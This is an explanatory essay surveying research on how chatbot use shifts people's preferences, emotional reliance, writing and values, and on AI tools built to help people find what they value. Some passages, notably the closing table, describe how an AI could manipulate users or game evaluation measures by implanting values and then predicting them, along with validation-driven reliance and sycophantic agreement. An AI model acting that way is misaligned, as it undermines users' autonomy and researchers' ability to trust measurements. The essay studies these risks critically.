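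The first row also shows that, before any of the daily conversations, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. This is a problem because random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large with roughly 330 people in each group. Regression to the mean can't explain the personal group's later rise, since it would have lowered that group's high initial figure. The difference between the groups also remained after the researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences. But this adjustment can't correct for everything else that might distinguish people who were already willing to confide in a chatbot.

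Dropouts could have contributed to the imbalance. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 were included in the analysis, and many of the others had missed daily tasks. People who hated telling ChatGPT about their private lives had a good reason to quit the personal group, but not a group discussing the history of technology. If such people left, those who remained in the personal group would have been keener on AI at the start and perhaps easier to win over.

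The researchers also didn't observe whom people talked to, so the 10-point fall in the share of participants choosing a human for personal issues doesn't necessarily mean that they had fewer conversations with friends. A participant who had just spent four weeks confiding in ChatGPT might have ticked "chatbot" because it was now an obvious answer, then called a friend the next time something went wrong.

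People also tended to choose AI if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. Validation may attract people, or those who talk a lot about their problems may get more validation and already like confiding in AI.

### Learning or forming a habit

People might choose AI more often because they have learned that it is good at emotional support, just as they might switch to a better dentist. Or a month of daily use might have made it a habit. Someone who had learned that the AI was helpful would leave if it got worse or if they found a better listener, while someone with a habit might stay.

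The laboratory results look like learning, because five minutes is too short to form a habit and people's beliefs about their partner changed along with their choices. People learned about humans as well as AI, since the strangers turned out kinder than expected.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 981 people as the 28-day study. If dependence had caused the shift toward AI, the personal group should have become the most dependent, since its preferences moved the most. Instead, it ended with slightly less emotional dependence and problematic use than the open-ended group. The differences were tiny, at most 0.06 points on scales spanning only a few points, but they are some evidence against dependence as the cause.

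Fang and colleagues also found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations. The study had no group that went without AI, so it cannot show whether a month of use was good or bad for people overall.

Learning explains Kirk and colleagues' results less well. People who found their model less engaging and less understanding over time had learned something unfavourable about it, yet on average they became sadder to leave it. Some of them may have formed a habit, or missed a pleasant part of their daily routine.

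A more direct test of habit is whether people carry on after the payments stop. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The chatbot made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study period, the researchers asked people whether they had continued. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

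This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually addictive for the average person. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and someone who downloads Replika because they are lonely might respond differently. Midway through the study, the Replika group reported wanting company and someone to talk to more than the word-game group did, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Perhaps the conversations briefly made people want company more without satisfying that desire.

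### After a year

Studies of existing companion users can follow people who sought the technology out, but the researchers did not assign them to use it. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start tended to remain heavy users. At the second survey, they also used it more for companionship and confided in it more than other users did, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done both at the start.

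The 331 people who still used chatbots also became more likely to describe their relationship with the characters as something like companionship. When asked to describe it in a few words, 173 of them mentioned this in the first survey and 217 did in the second. This fits the view that people can come to want company from a chatbot they first used for something else. But 108 of the 439 people, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether within the year.

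In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone whose friends moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, even if the app displaced no one. The links were also weak, and 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment site.

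People may want the same things from a new chatbot as from one they already use. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk once a week to a plain chatbot built for the study. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. If this also happens outside the study, a person used to a devoted companion may soon look for the same devotion in an ordinary assistant.

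The only long follow-up of people assigned to emotional AI use detected no lasting change. In a 2024 experiment, one group used an assistant for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, talking through personal struggles and building an emotional connection with it. Another group used AI as they normally would. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the participants a year later and found no detectable difference between the groups in dependence on AI, problematic use, loneliness or reasons for using AI. The groups had only 69 and 45 people left, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The comparison group had also been free to use AI throughout, and might have caught up.

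People's earlier motives were more informative. Those who had turned to AI for company or escape, even a little, scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for most of this link, rather than how often people used it. The measures overlap, though, because the problematic use scale includes questions about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint, so serious problems were also rare.

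Suh and colleagues found that these motives were fairly stable: people's answers before the experiment had a correlation of 0.73 with their answers about fourteen months later. This suggests that much of what people want from AI comes from the person rather than the product. But the correlation shows only that people kept roughly the same order relative to one another. It would be just as high if a year of using chatbots had made everyone want AI company a little more.

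## How small shifts could add up across a population

A change that everyone shares is easy to miss, because people tend to judge themselves against others who have changed too. AI is more likely than human advisers to cause such changes, because hundreds of millions of people consult the same few assistants, which could nudge them all in the same direction. Later models also learn partly from what those people write and how they rate answers, so a model could pick up a preference that an earlier one helped create.

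### A toy model of the loop

Some simple arithmetic shows what this loop could do. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose one number describes how strongly each person puts career ahead of family, and the population's average starts at 0. The AI model sits b = 0.2 above that average. Each round, everyone moves a fraction a = 0.1 of the way toward the model:

new view = old view + a × (model's position − old view)

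The developer then retrains the model on what people now say, which puts it 0.2 above the new average.

If an ambitious person starts at +1 and a family-minded person starts at −1, they are at +0.92 and −0.88 after one round, and at about +0.55 and −0.15 after ten. By then the gap between them has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its original size. The average rises by a × b = 0.02 each round for as long as the loop runs.

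The gap shrinks because everyone listens to the same model, so it would shrink even if the developer never retrained it. But the endless drift requires retraining, because a model that stayed at 0.2 would pull the average up to 0.2 and no further.

People also have families, jobs, religions and memories that pull them back toward what they thought before. We can add a pull of c = 0.1 toward each person's own starting view:

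new view = old view + a × (model's position − old view) + c × (starting view − old view)

The average now stops drifting at ab/c = 0.2, where the two pulls balance. A share c/(a + c) of the original differences survives, here half. The ambitious person ends up at +0.7 and the family-minded one at −0.3. The table shows how strongly these results depend on c.

| Pull toward own starting view (c) | Average stops at | Differences that survive |
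|---|---|---|
| 0 | never stops | none |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 75% |

So the same assistant could transform one population and barely affect another, depending on how strong people's independent influences are. Nobody has measured c over years. The shifts that Rahman and colleagues found had mostly faded by the next round, and people's value profiles did not converge on one ranking, so the pull of these influences may be strong after a single chat. But it could weaken between generations, because a child's starting view is not independent of AI if the child's parents, teachers and friends all consult the same assistants.

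### One turn of the loop

There is good evidence that people move toward an AI's position, at least briefly. Experiments on writing assistants show this, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that among 2,004 people who saw mock search results, those shown an AI summary moved toward its stance on the issue.

Retraining a model on people's current views should remove any lean that came only from old data. The model might still lean further than the population does, for at least one reason. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that training can exaggerate whatever lean people have.

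Fifty people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labelled groups "more sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network, giving their own answer before seeing the network's. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50% before they saw the network's answers to 61% in the last block of trials.

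The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When answers are hard to predict, a system can get more of them right by favouring the slightly more common one. When trained on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", the network learned to output "more sad" every time.

When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, the bias did not grow. Participants also deferred to the AI more often, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with it, compared with 11% of disagreements with a human. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a human, the figure was 17%, so the AI label accounted for much of the difference.

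The experiment completed the loop only once, because nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers. It didn't test whether the bias lasted. The task also had right answers, which questions about values may not have. Before interacting with the network, participants had a small bias that disappeared with practice, so they were correcting themselves, much like the pull c in the toy model. In a different task, an accurate algorithm made people's own judgments more accurate.

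Another experiment was closer to social attitudes. People picked the most likely financial manager from six faces, then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards they picked the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A group that instead saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

### Writing that grows more alike

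The best evidence that AI makes people more similar concerns how they write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

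The researchers compared the texts by converting each one into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, then measuring how closely the lists matched. A score of 1 means two lists point in exactly the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A program trained to identify the writer's nationality correctly classified 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

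The AI suggestions moved Indians' writing toward the Americans' unaided style more than they moved Americans' writing toward the Indians'. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used AI tended to mention family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

The Indians in this experiment may have cared about Diwali just as much whether or not they wrote with AI. All participants completed a short values survey after writing, but Agarwal and colleagues used it only to confirm that the two nationalities differed, which they did on eight of ten values. The researchers did not report whether people who wrote with AI answered differently from those who wrote without it. With so few participants, that comparison could have detected only a large effect, but it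 would have directly tested whether writing with AI affected people's values.

Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether writing is converging. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier finding by Liu that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Some common measures of similarity give longer texts higher scores regardless of content. Cutting the same comments to different lengths changed their similarity scores eight times as much as ChatGPT supposedly had. The researchers also replaced every comment with a random one of the same length. This removed any real convergence but still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Once they corrected for length, that difference was no longer significant. An apparent convergence on technical question-and-answer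 sites also disappeared.

This doesn't undermine the main experimental results. Agarwal and colleagues assigned people to AI at random, and their texts were of similar length. Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known experiment in which some writers got a story idea from an AI, and found that those writers' stories were still more alike than the stories people wrote unaided.

### Similar words, different ideas

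Ideas may stay varied even where wording converges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Programmers often set a "random seed", a number that makes a program's results repeatable. The choice is largely arbitrary, but 42 has long been popular because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% by May 2026.

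The code also became more alike in its variable names and other routine details, but Burtch found no significant convergence in how contestants approached the problem. He argues that people specify the approach and leave the details to the AI, so only the details converge. However, contests reward original solutions, which may have kept the approaches diverse. And contests with more signs of AI use did have slightly more similar approaches on one of two measures.

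Burtch's explanation suggests when values might converge too. Someone who asks an assistant to politely decline a wedding invitation has already decided not to go, so only the polite wording becomes standard. Asking whether to go leaves more of the decision to the AI. If millions of people ask that and follow the answer, their choices could converge even though they still care about different things.

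When an AI helps with wording, it can also change what a text says. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Among those who let an AI write much of the text, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so perhaps those without a firm opinion relied on it more. But Abdulhai and colleagues also gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The models shifted the essays' meaning in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. Students who revised their own essays changed the meaning less and in more varied ways.

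The same research looked at reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference and found that 21% of the reviews were AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. AI-generated reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance, and their scores were a full point higher on average. If a conference bases its decisions on reviews, this difference in weighting can affect which papers it accepts, even if the reviewers who submitted them value clarity as much as ever.

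### Opinions that moved without converging

If everyone moved toward one shared position, the spread of their opinions would shrink. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found no sign of such shrinking. In the study, 4,088 US adults rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a chat with one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave.

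About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the chat had changed their views, and the six models had similar effects. But the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points. This increase was not significantly different from the increase in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it doesn't show that AI makes people's opinions diverge. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed.

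Earlier groups of citizens had discussed the same proposals with each other and questioned experts, and their opinions had moved closer together. Hewitt and colleagues found that the models shifted average opinion in broadly the same direction as these discussions had. Perhaps people converge more when they have to answer someone who disagrees with them. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user might leave both sides where they were, though the experiment didn't test this.

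There is little evidence so far on networks where people and AI exchange views. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) found that a mixed network converged faster than an all-human one, but the researchers ran each network only once. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks of AIs lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed networks balanced creativity and diversity better. The way people use a model also matters. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that changing the prompt could make the same model increase the diversity of student essays.

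### The lock-in hypothesis

A population might converge on the same ideas and then be unable to move away from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* as a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. They suggest that AI could cause it by repeating people's own beliefs back to them as if they were independent evidence.

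In their mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each round, every user gets some new evidence, tells the AI their current view and hears its summary of everyone's views. The summary already includes the user's earlier view, but the user doesn't allow for this and so counts the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from the user's inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer if:

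(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. With 100 users, the group crosses the threshold if both numbers are just above 0.1. New evidence can't correct the group after that, because the evidence accumulates steadily while the double-counted confidence grows exponentially. This result is bleaker than the toy model's, where even a weak independent influence eventually stops the drift.

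The threshold is low only because the AI treats 100 users' views as 100 separate pieces of evidence. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each member of a large group less weight, and that fact-checking and abilities AI doesn't learn from people could also prevent lock-in.

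In one simulation, language models played 100 people and an authority that summarized their views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions gathered near one extreme. The simulated people were told to consult the authority and update their views, and they had no friends or experiences that could have moderated their views.

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real-world conversations between about 167,000 people and early versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of ideas related to morality, politics or religion in what users wrote. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when each of three new model versions arrived, as would be expected from a feedback loop. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six diversity measures pointed to a decline,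 but the decline was statistically significant for only two.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and it reveals little about values themselves. The measure tracks the subjects people raise, not the positions they take, so two users who both ask about abortion count as similar even if they disagree completely. A new version might also attract different uses. The results justify the randomized study they recommend, but don't show that anyone's values have become locked in.

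*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who start with some evidence and then repeatedly average the views of those they listen to, including an AI. It shows mathematically that the AI's effect on the group's accuracy depends on how quickly it is retrained. If the AI updates slowly, some choices of training data bring the group closer to the truth across a wide range of societies. If it updates too quickly, no choice does so reliably, because the AI keeps learning from views it has just influenced. Local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, help in every case. The model concerns facts, and values may have no equivalent correct answer. But it also shows that an AI can change whose views count most in the eventual consensus, which matters for values too.

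### One population or several

The toy model assumes that everyone uses the same AI. If people instead choose models that suit their politics, each side's feedback could train a different model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accuracy.

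The researchers then trained two copies of each model on simulated ratings, 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. In a smaller test, mixing everyone's ratings together cut disagreement between the copies from 32% to 4%.

Suppose that in the toy model each party's AI is 0.2 further from the centre than the party's average. If nothing pulls people back, people within each party become more alike, while the gap between the parties grows by 0.04 a round. Törnberg and colleagues got a similar spiral in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, under some settings but not others. They haven't shown that real users would notice such differences between models and switch because of them.

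Pooling everyone's ratings may prevent this split, but it also puts everyone back in a single loop. Someone still has to decide how much weight minorities get, and Törnberg and colleagues think that choice should be open to democratic debate.

### Vallor's mirror

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who also wrote about moral deskilling, compares AI models to mirrors in her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*. The models learn from records of what people have said and done, but have no experience of what they reflect. They make whatever people recorded most often look normal, and they obscure the lives and values of those who left few records. Vallor worries that people will mistake this image for an accurate picture of humanity and use it to decide what to do next. Problems such as climate change may require values that past societies rarely practised, and a system that extends old patterns is a poor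 guide to those values.

A model trained on everything printed in English by 1750 would have learned that most writers treated slavery as an ordinary trade. People who relied on the model for moral advice might have taken longer to see that slavery was wrong. If developers have a duty not to block legitimate value change, the model's developers could have violated it even if the model accurately described what people then believed.

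Current models show evidence of this kind of slant. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, the psychologist Yalda Daryani and her colleagues say that models favour individual freedom and fairness, and put less emphasis on tradition, authority and community. Vallor's argument doesn't depend on that slant, though, because even a model that perfectly represented every living culture would reflect only values that people already had.

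One reply is that old records contain dissent as well as the majority view. The 1750 model's training data would also have included a few Quaker attacks on slavery, and the model could have shown them to people who would otherwise never have seen them. New values often start as minority views, or as old principles that someone extends to people who had been left out. A model can help with both if it explains an unfamiliar position well. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research finding that people resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them, because they consider it less biased and less intent on persuading them.

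The reply shows that AI doesn't have to hold values back, but exposure to a view depends on what people ask and what the model offers unprompted. A chatbot in 1750 would have given the Quakers' arguments to someone who asked for the best case against slavery, but it might have given someone who asked how to invest in sugar only a list of plantations. And if people are less guarded with a chatbot, they will also be more open to the majority's view, which means a larger value of a in the toy model.

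## Conversations designed to help people find out what they value

Researchers have built AI systems that mainly ask people questions, hoping to bring out values they already hold. Someone who asked the 1750 chatbot about sugar, for example, might have learned more about their own values if it had first asked whether they would accept a plantation's conditions for their own children. But Rahman and colleagues found that a chatbot can shift people's priorities without recommending anything.

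### Adjusting principles and cases until they fit

The philosopher John Rawls coined the term "reflective equilibrium" for a state in which a person's general principles fit their judgments about particular cases. When the two conflict, the person can change either one. Someone may believe that lying is always wrong, but also that it was right to lie to the secret police about a hidden family. They can add an exception to the principle or decide that the lie was wrong.

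Suppose the person with the job offer tells an AI that they should stay because a partner's wishes come first. The AI asks whether their partner should turn down a similar offer. "No, I'd tell them to go," the person says. The AI points out that this doesn't fit the principle and asks what makes the two cases different. The person can't find a difference, so they revise the principle: neither partner should give up something that matters a lot to spare the other something that matters a little. The AI then asks what they would do if the new job were only slightly better than the old one. They would stay, which fits the revised principle.

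But the person is still uneasy, and mentions for the second time that their partner "would get used to it". The AI tries to put the worry into words: "Are you afraid they'd agree to move without really wanting to?" The person says that's exactly it. The AI then raises a possible objection, that the partner is an adult and second-guessing their agreement is a way of deciding for them. The person thinks this is fair and decides to ask the partner directly.

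A person reaches narrow reflective equilibrium when their own principles and judgments fit each other. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires testing them against rival moral views and relevant facts, so it matters that the AI presents the other side. If an AI describes a fear to someone and their view becomes more consistent, it is hard to tell whether they had that fear beforehand.

### Questions from a language model

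In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether a model could learn what people want by questioning them for five minutes. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave others invented cases to judge. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and two further groups, for the articles subject only, labelled examples from an existing collection.

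Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said or written. If it gave a 0.8 probability of "yes", it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Predictions were better after questioning than after participants wrote paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted. In the bread task, the advantage over paragraphs could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

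Specific cases can help because people's general descriptions leave things out. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Another, asked about stealing bread from a large corporation, said it would be fine to feed their family but not to get revenge on the company, a distinction few people would think to include in a general description.

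Li and colleagues measured how well a model could predict answers that participants gave minutes later. The results show that the model had learned about the participants, but not that the participants had learned about themselves. The researchers also checked whether the questions had changed people's preferences. For each new case, about the same share of people said yes whether GPT-4 had questioned them or they had written a paragraph. This is some evidence that the questions didn't shift people's answers in one direction overall. But the comparison would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out, and each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic.

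### A map of wiser values

A model can predict someone's answers without any information about the reasons for them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to find those reasons. They define a value more narrowly than usual, as a set of things a person pays attention to for their own sake when making a choice. When you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, for example, whether it suits an intimate conversation counts, but not whether it is open.

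The study's 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or what a person they admired would pay attention to. It summarized the result on a "values card", which participants could edit until they were satisfied. About 97% ended up with a card.

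GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the character had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The resulting map, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow runs from giving people a list of diverse viewpoints to helping them put their own understanding into words, which participants judged wiser.

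The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web search, which gives more weight to arrows from values that rank highly themselves. As more votes came in, "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose to the top of this ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests the method can give weight to relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance, though it is only one example.

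Klingefjord and colleagues mostly measured satisfaction. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly on the map. Participants also rated the process above an existing method in which people submit and vote on short statements. Many said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

The arrows are less convincing, because the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a persuasive story might sway people. They could test this by giving another group equally persuasive stories about the opposite change, such as a counsellor who learns to offer more viewpoints instead of drawing people out. If readers approved of that change too, the arrow would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

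### Statements a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps groups find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), members of small groups wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings like ranked-choice ballots and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked these drafts and criticized the winner, and the system used their comments to write new drafts for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

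Tessler and colleagues report that, in research with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, while groups that only shared their opinions were not, so hearing what others thought can't by itself explain the change.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay by some of the same researchers, attributes the high approval mainly to the simulated election. The system searches for wording that people will accept, so their approval shows that the search worked, but not that anyone understood their own values better. A couple arguing about the job offer might both accept "we'll move, but come back every month", one out of loyalty and the other because they are tired of arguing.

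Participants could have become less divided because they learned something or because they felt pressure to conform. The essay reports that the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after the round of criticism, which is evidence against simple pressure from the majority. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. People who never have to answer each other directly may reach an agreement without learning why the other side cares.

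### Assistants that ask about what is missing

More recent work has tried to adapt the questions to what each person has overlooked. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) recruited 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, move to a new city or have a child. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then had at least ten exchanges with one of two assistants, neither of which gave advice.

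The adaptive assistant, Reflecti-Mate, sorted each person's thoughts into three main categories: internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential (past events). It scored each category by adding the number of thoughts to the number of supporting details. Someone who mentioned three external thoughts with four supporting details, one feeling with no details, and no past events would score 7 for external, 1 for internal and 0 for experiential. The assistant might then ask what lessons from their past could help. At other times it asked Socratic questions about the reasons for something the person had already said. The comparison assistant used the same language model and had instructions to broaden and deepen people's thinking, but it did not keep these scores.

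Of those who used the adaptive assistant, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of those who used the comparison assistant. The two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions had helped them elaborate. Only the comparison assistant pushed people toward more analytical language, whatever style they had started with.

The study's design partly explains these results. The adaptive assistant had scripted questions such as "what does your heart want?", so people used more emotional words in reply and recognized "heart" in the survey. Tarvirdians and colleagues did not ask for a final decision or follow up on what people chose. The typical participant had rated the clarity of their decision at 4 out of 5 before they began, so many may have had little left to find out. Ten participants complained about the lack of advice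 or said they had expected some.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that focuses on presenting the other side. A user picks a divisive issue such as abortion or immigration, explains their belief and the values behind it, and corrects the AI's summary. A separate AI then writes a profile of an opponent, with core values and commitments they won't give up, and another AI argues from that profile. Fixing the opponent's views in advance is meant to stop the AI from drifting into agreement with the user.

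CONSIDER is meant to help users understand their own position better, whether or not they change it. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. Users might treat the conversation as a debate to win, or become more entrenched because they feel attacked. They might also adopt the AI's summary of their beliefs as their own. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values.

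### An adviser that applies your own principles

An AI could also tell people what their principles imply. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed such a system in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They based it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer applies one moral standard to everybody, but the artificial adviser would take each user's principles and values into account. Someone who cares about both animal welfare and local farmers could ask it where to buy food, and it could check far more facts than they have time to check themselves.

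Giubilini and Savulescu think an AI adviser that works from a person's own moral standards would strengthen that person's autonomy and help them reach both narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. People often fall short of their own standards because they are biased or overlook something, and an adviser could correct those mistakes without replacing the standards.

The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger objects that a personalized adviser would extrapolate cautiously from what a person already believes, leaving less room for moral development. According to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, she prefers a general adviser that exposes people to competing views. If the 18-year-old whose stepfather wanted him to study law told a personalized adviser that a good son obeys his parents, it would recommend law every time, and he might never discover that he rejects the principle.

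*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gives some reason to take this objection seriously. People who used an assistant programmed with duty-based principles became more inclined to judge by duties than a control group (d = 0.77), and those whose assistant favoured the best overall consequences became more inclined to judge by consequences (d = 0.67). An adviser programmed with the user's own principles might strengthen them in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that.

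Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that wide reflective equilibrium requires considering rival views, so a good adviser would question the 18-year-old's principle. But the adviser would then have to decide which principles to question and how hard to push, and the 18-year-old's principles might not settle that. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2025) therefore favour "inspiration machines" over machines that act as authorities. Inspiration machines use Socratic questions to develop people's own moral reasoning.

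### Was the value found or supplied?

People often feel that an AI has understood them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat casually with a chatbot for about a month. An AI then used the conversations to answer questions as each participant would, including questions the participants had written themselves, such as what love means to them. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing how the AI had produced it. On the questions they had written, answers based on their conversations averaged 4.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 for answers based on random values and 2.3 for answers based on opposite values. The AI had clearly picked up something about them, but the random-value answers scored as well as they did partly because some were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

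By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values, but the AI was only modestly accurate. When it filled in Schwartz's values questionnaire for each person, its answers came within one point of theirs on the six-point scale 64% of the time on average. Two people answering at random would come that close 44% of the time.

One participant had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6. The AI gave it a 2, explaining that he never talked about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues think the explanation was so fluent that he began to doubt a value he really held. Other participants also accepted the AI's answer, but for a better reason, because it made them realize they had misread the question. Both experiences can feel like an insight, so the feeling doesn't show whether the AI was right.

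*Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) compares chatbots to diaries, in which people work out a story about themselves by writing it down. A chatbot also asks questions and offers interpretations, so it helps write the story. In the conversation about the job, the person may have recognized an old fear when the AI suggested that their partner might agree without meaning it, or they may have been relieved to have any tidy explanation for their unease. If the AI had asked whether they were afraid of failing in the new job, they might also have said "that's exactly it."

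An AI that supplies values could do well on any of the usual measures.

| Measure | Where researchers used it | How an AI could do well by supplying a value |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Klingefjord and colleagues, Tarvirdians and colleagues, Yun and colleagues | Describe people in a way they like |
| Agreement | Tessler and colleagues | Move everyone toward the same view |
| Prediction of later answers | Li and colleagues | Persuade people, then predict what it persuaded them of |
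| Lasting endorsement | None of these studies | Persuade people so well that they stay persuaded |

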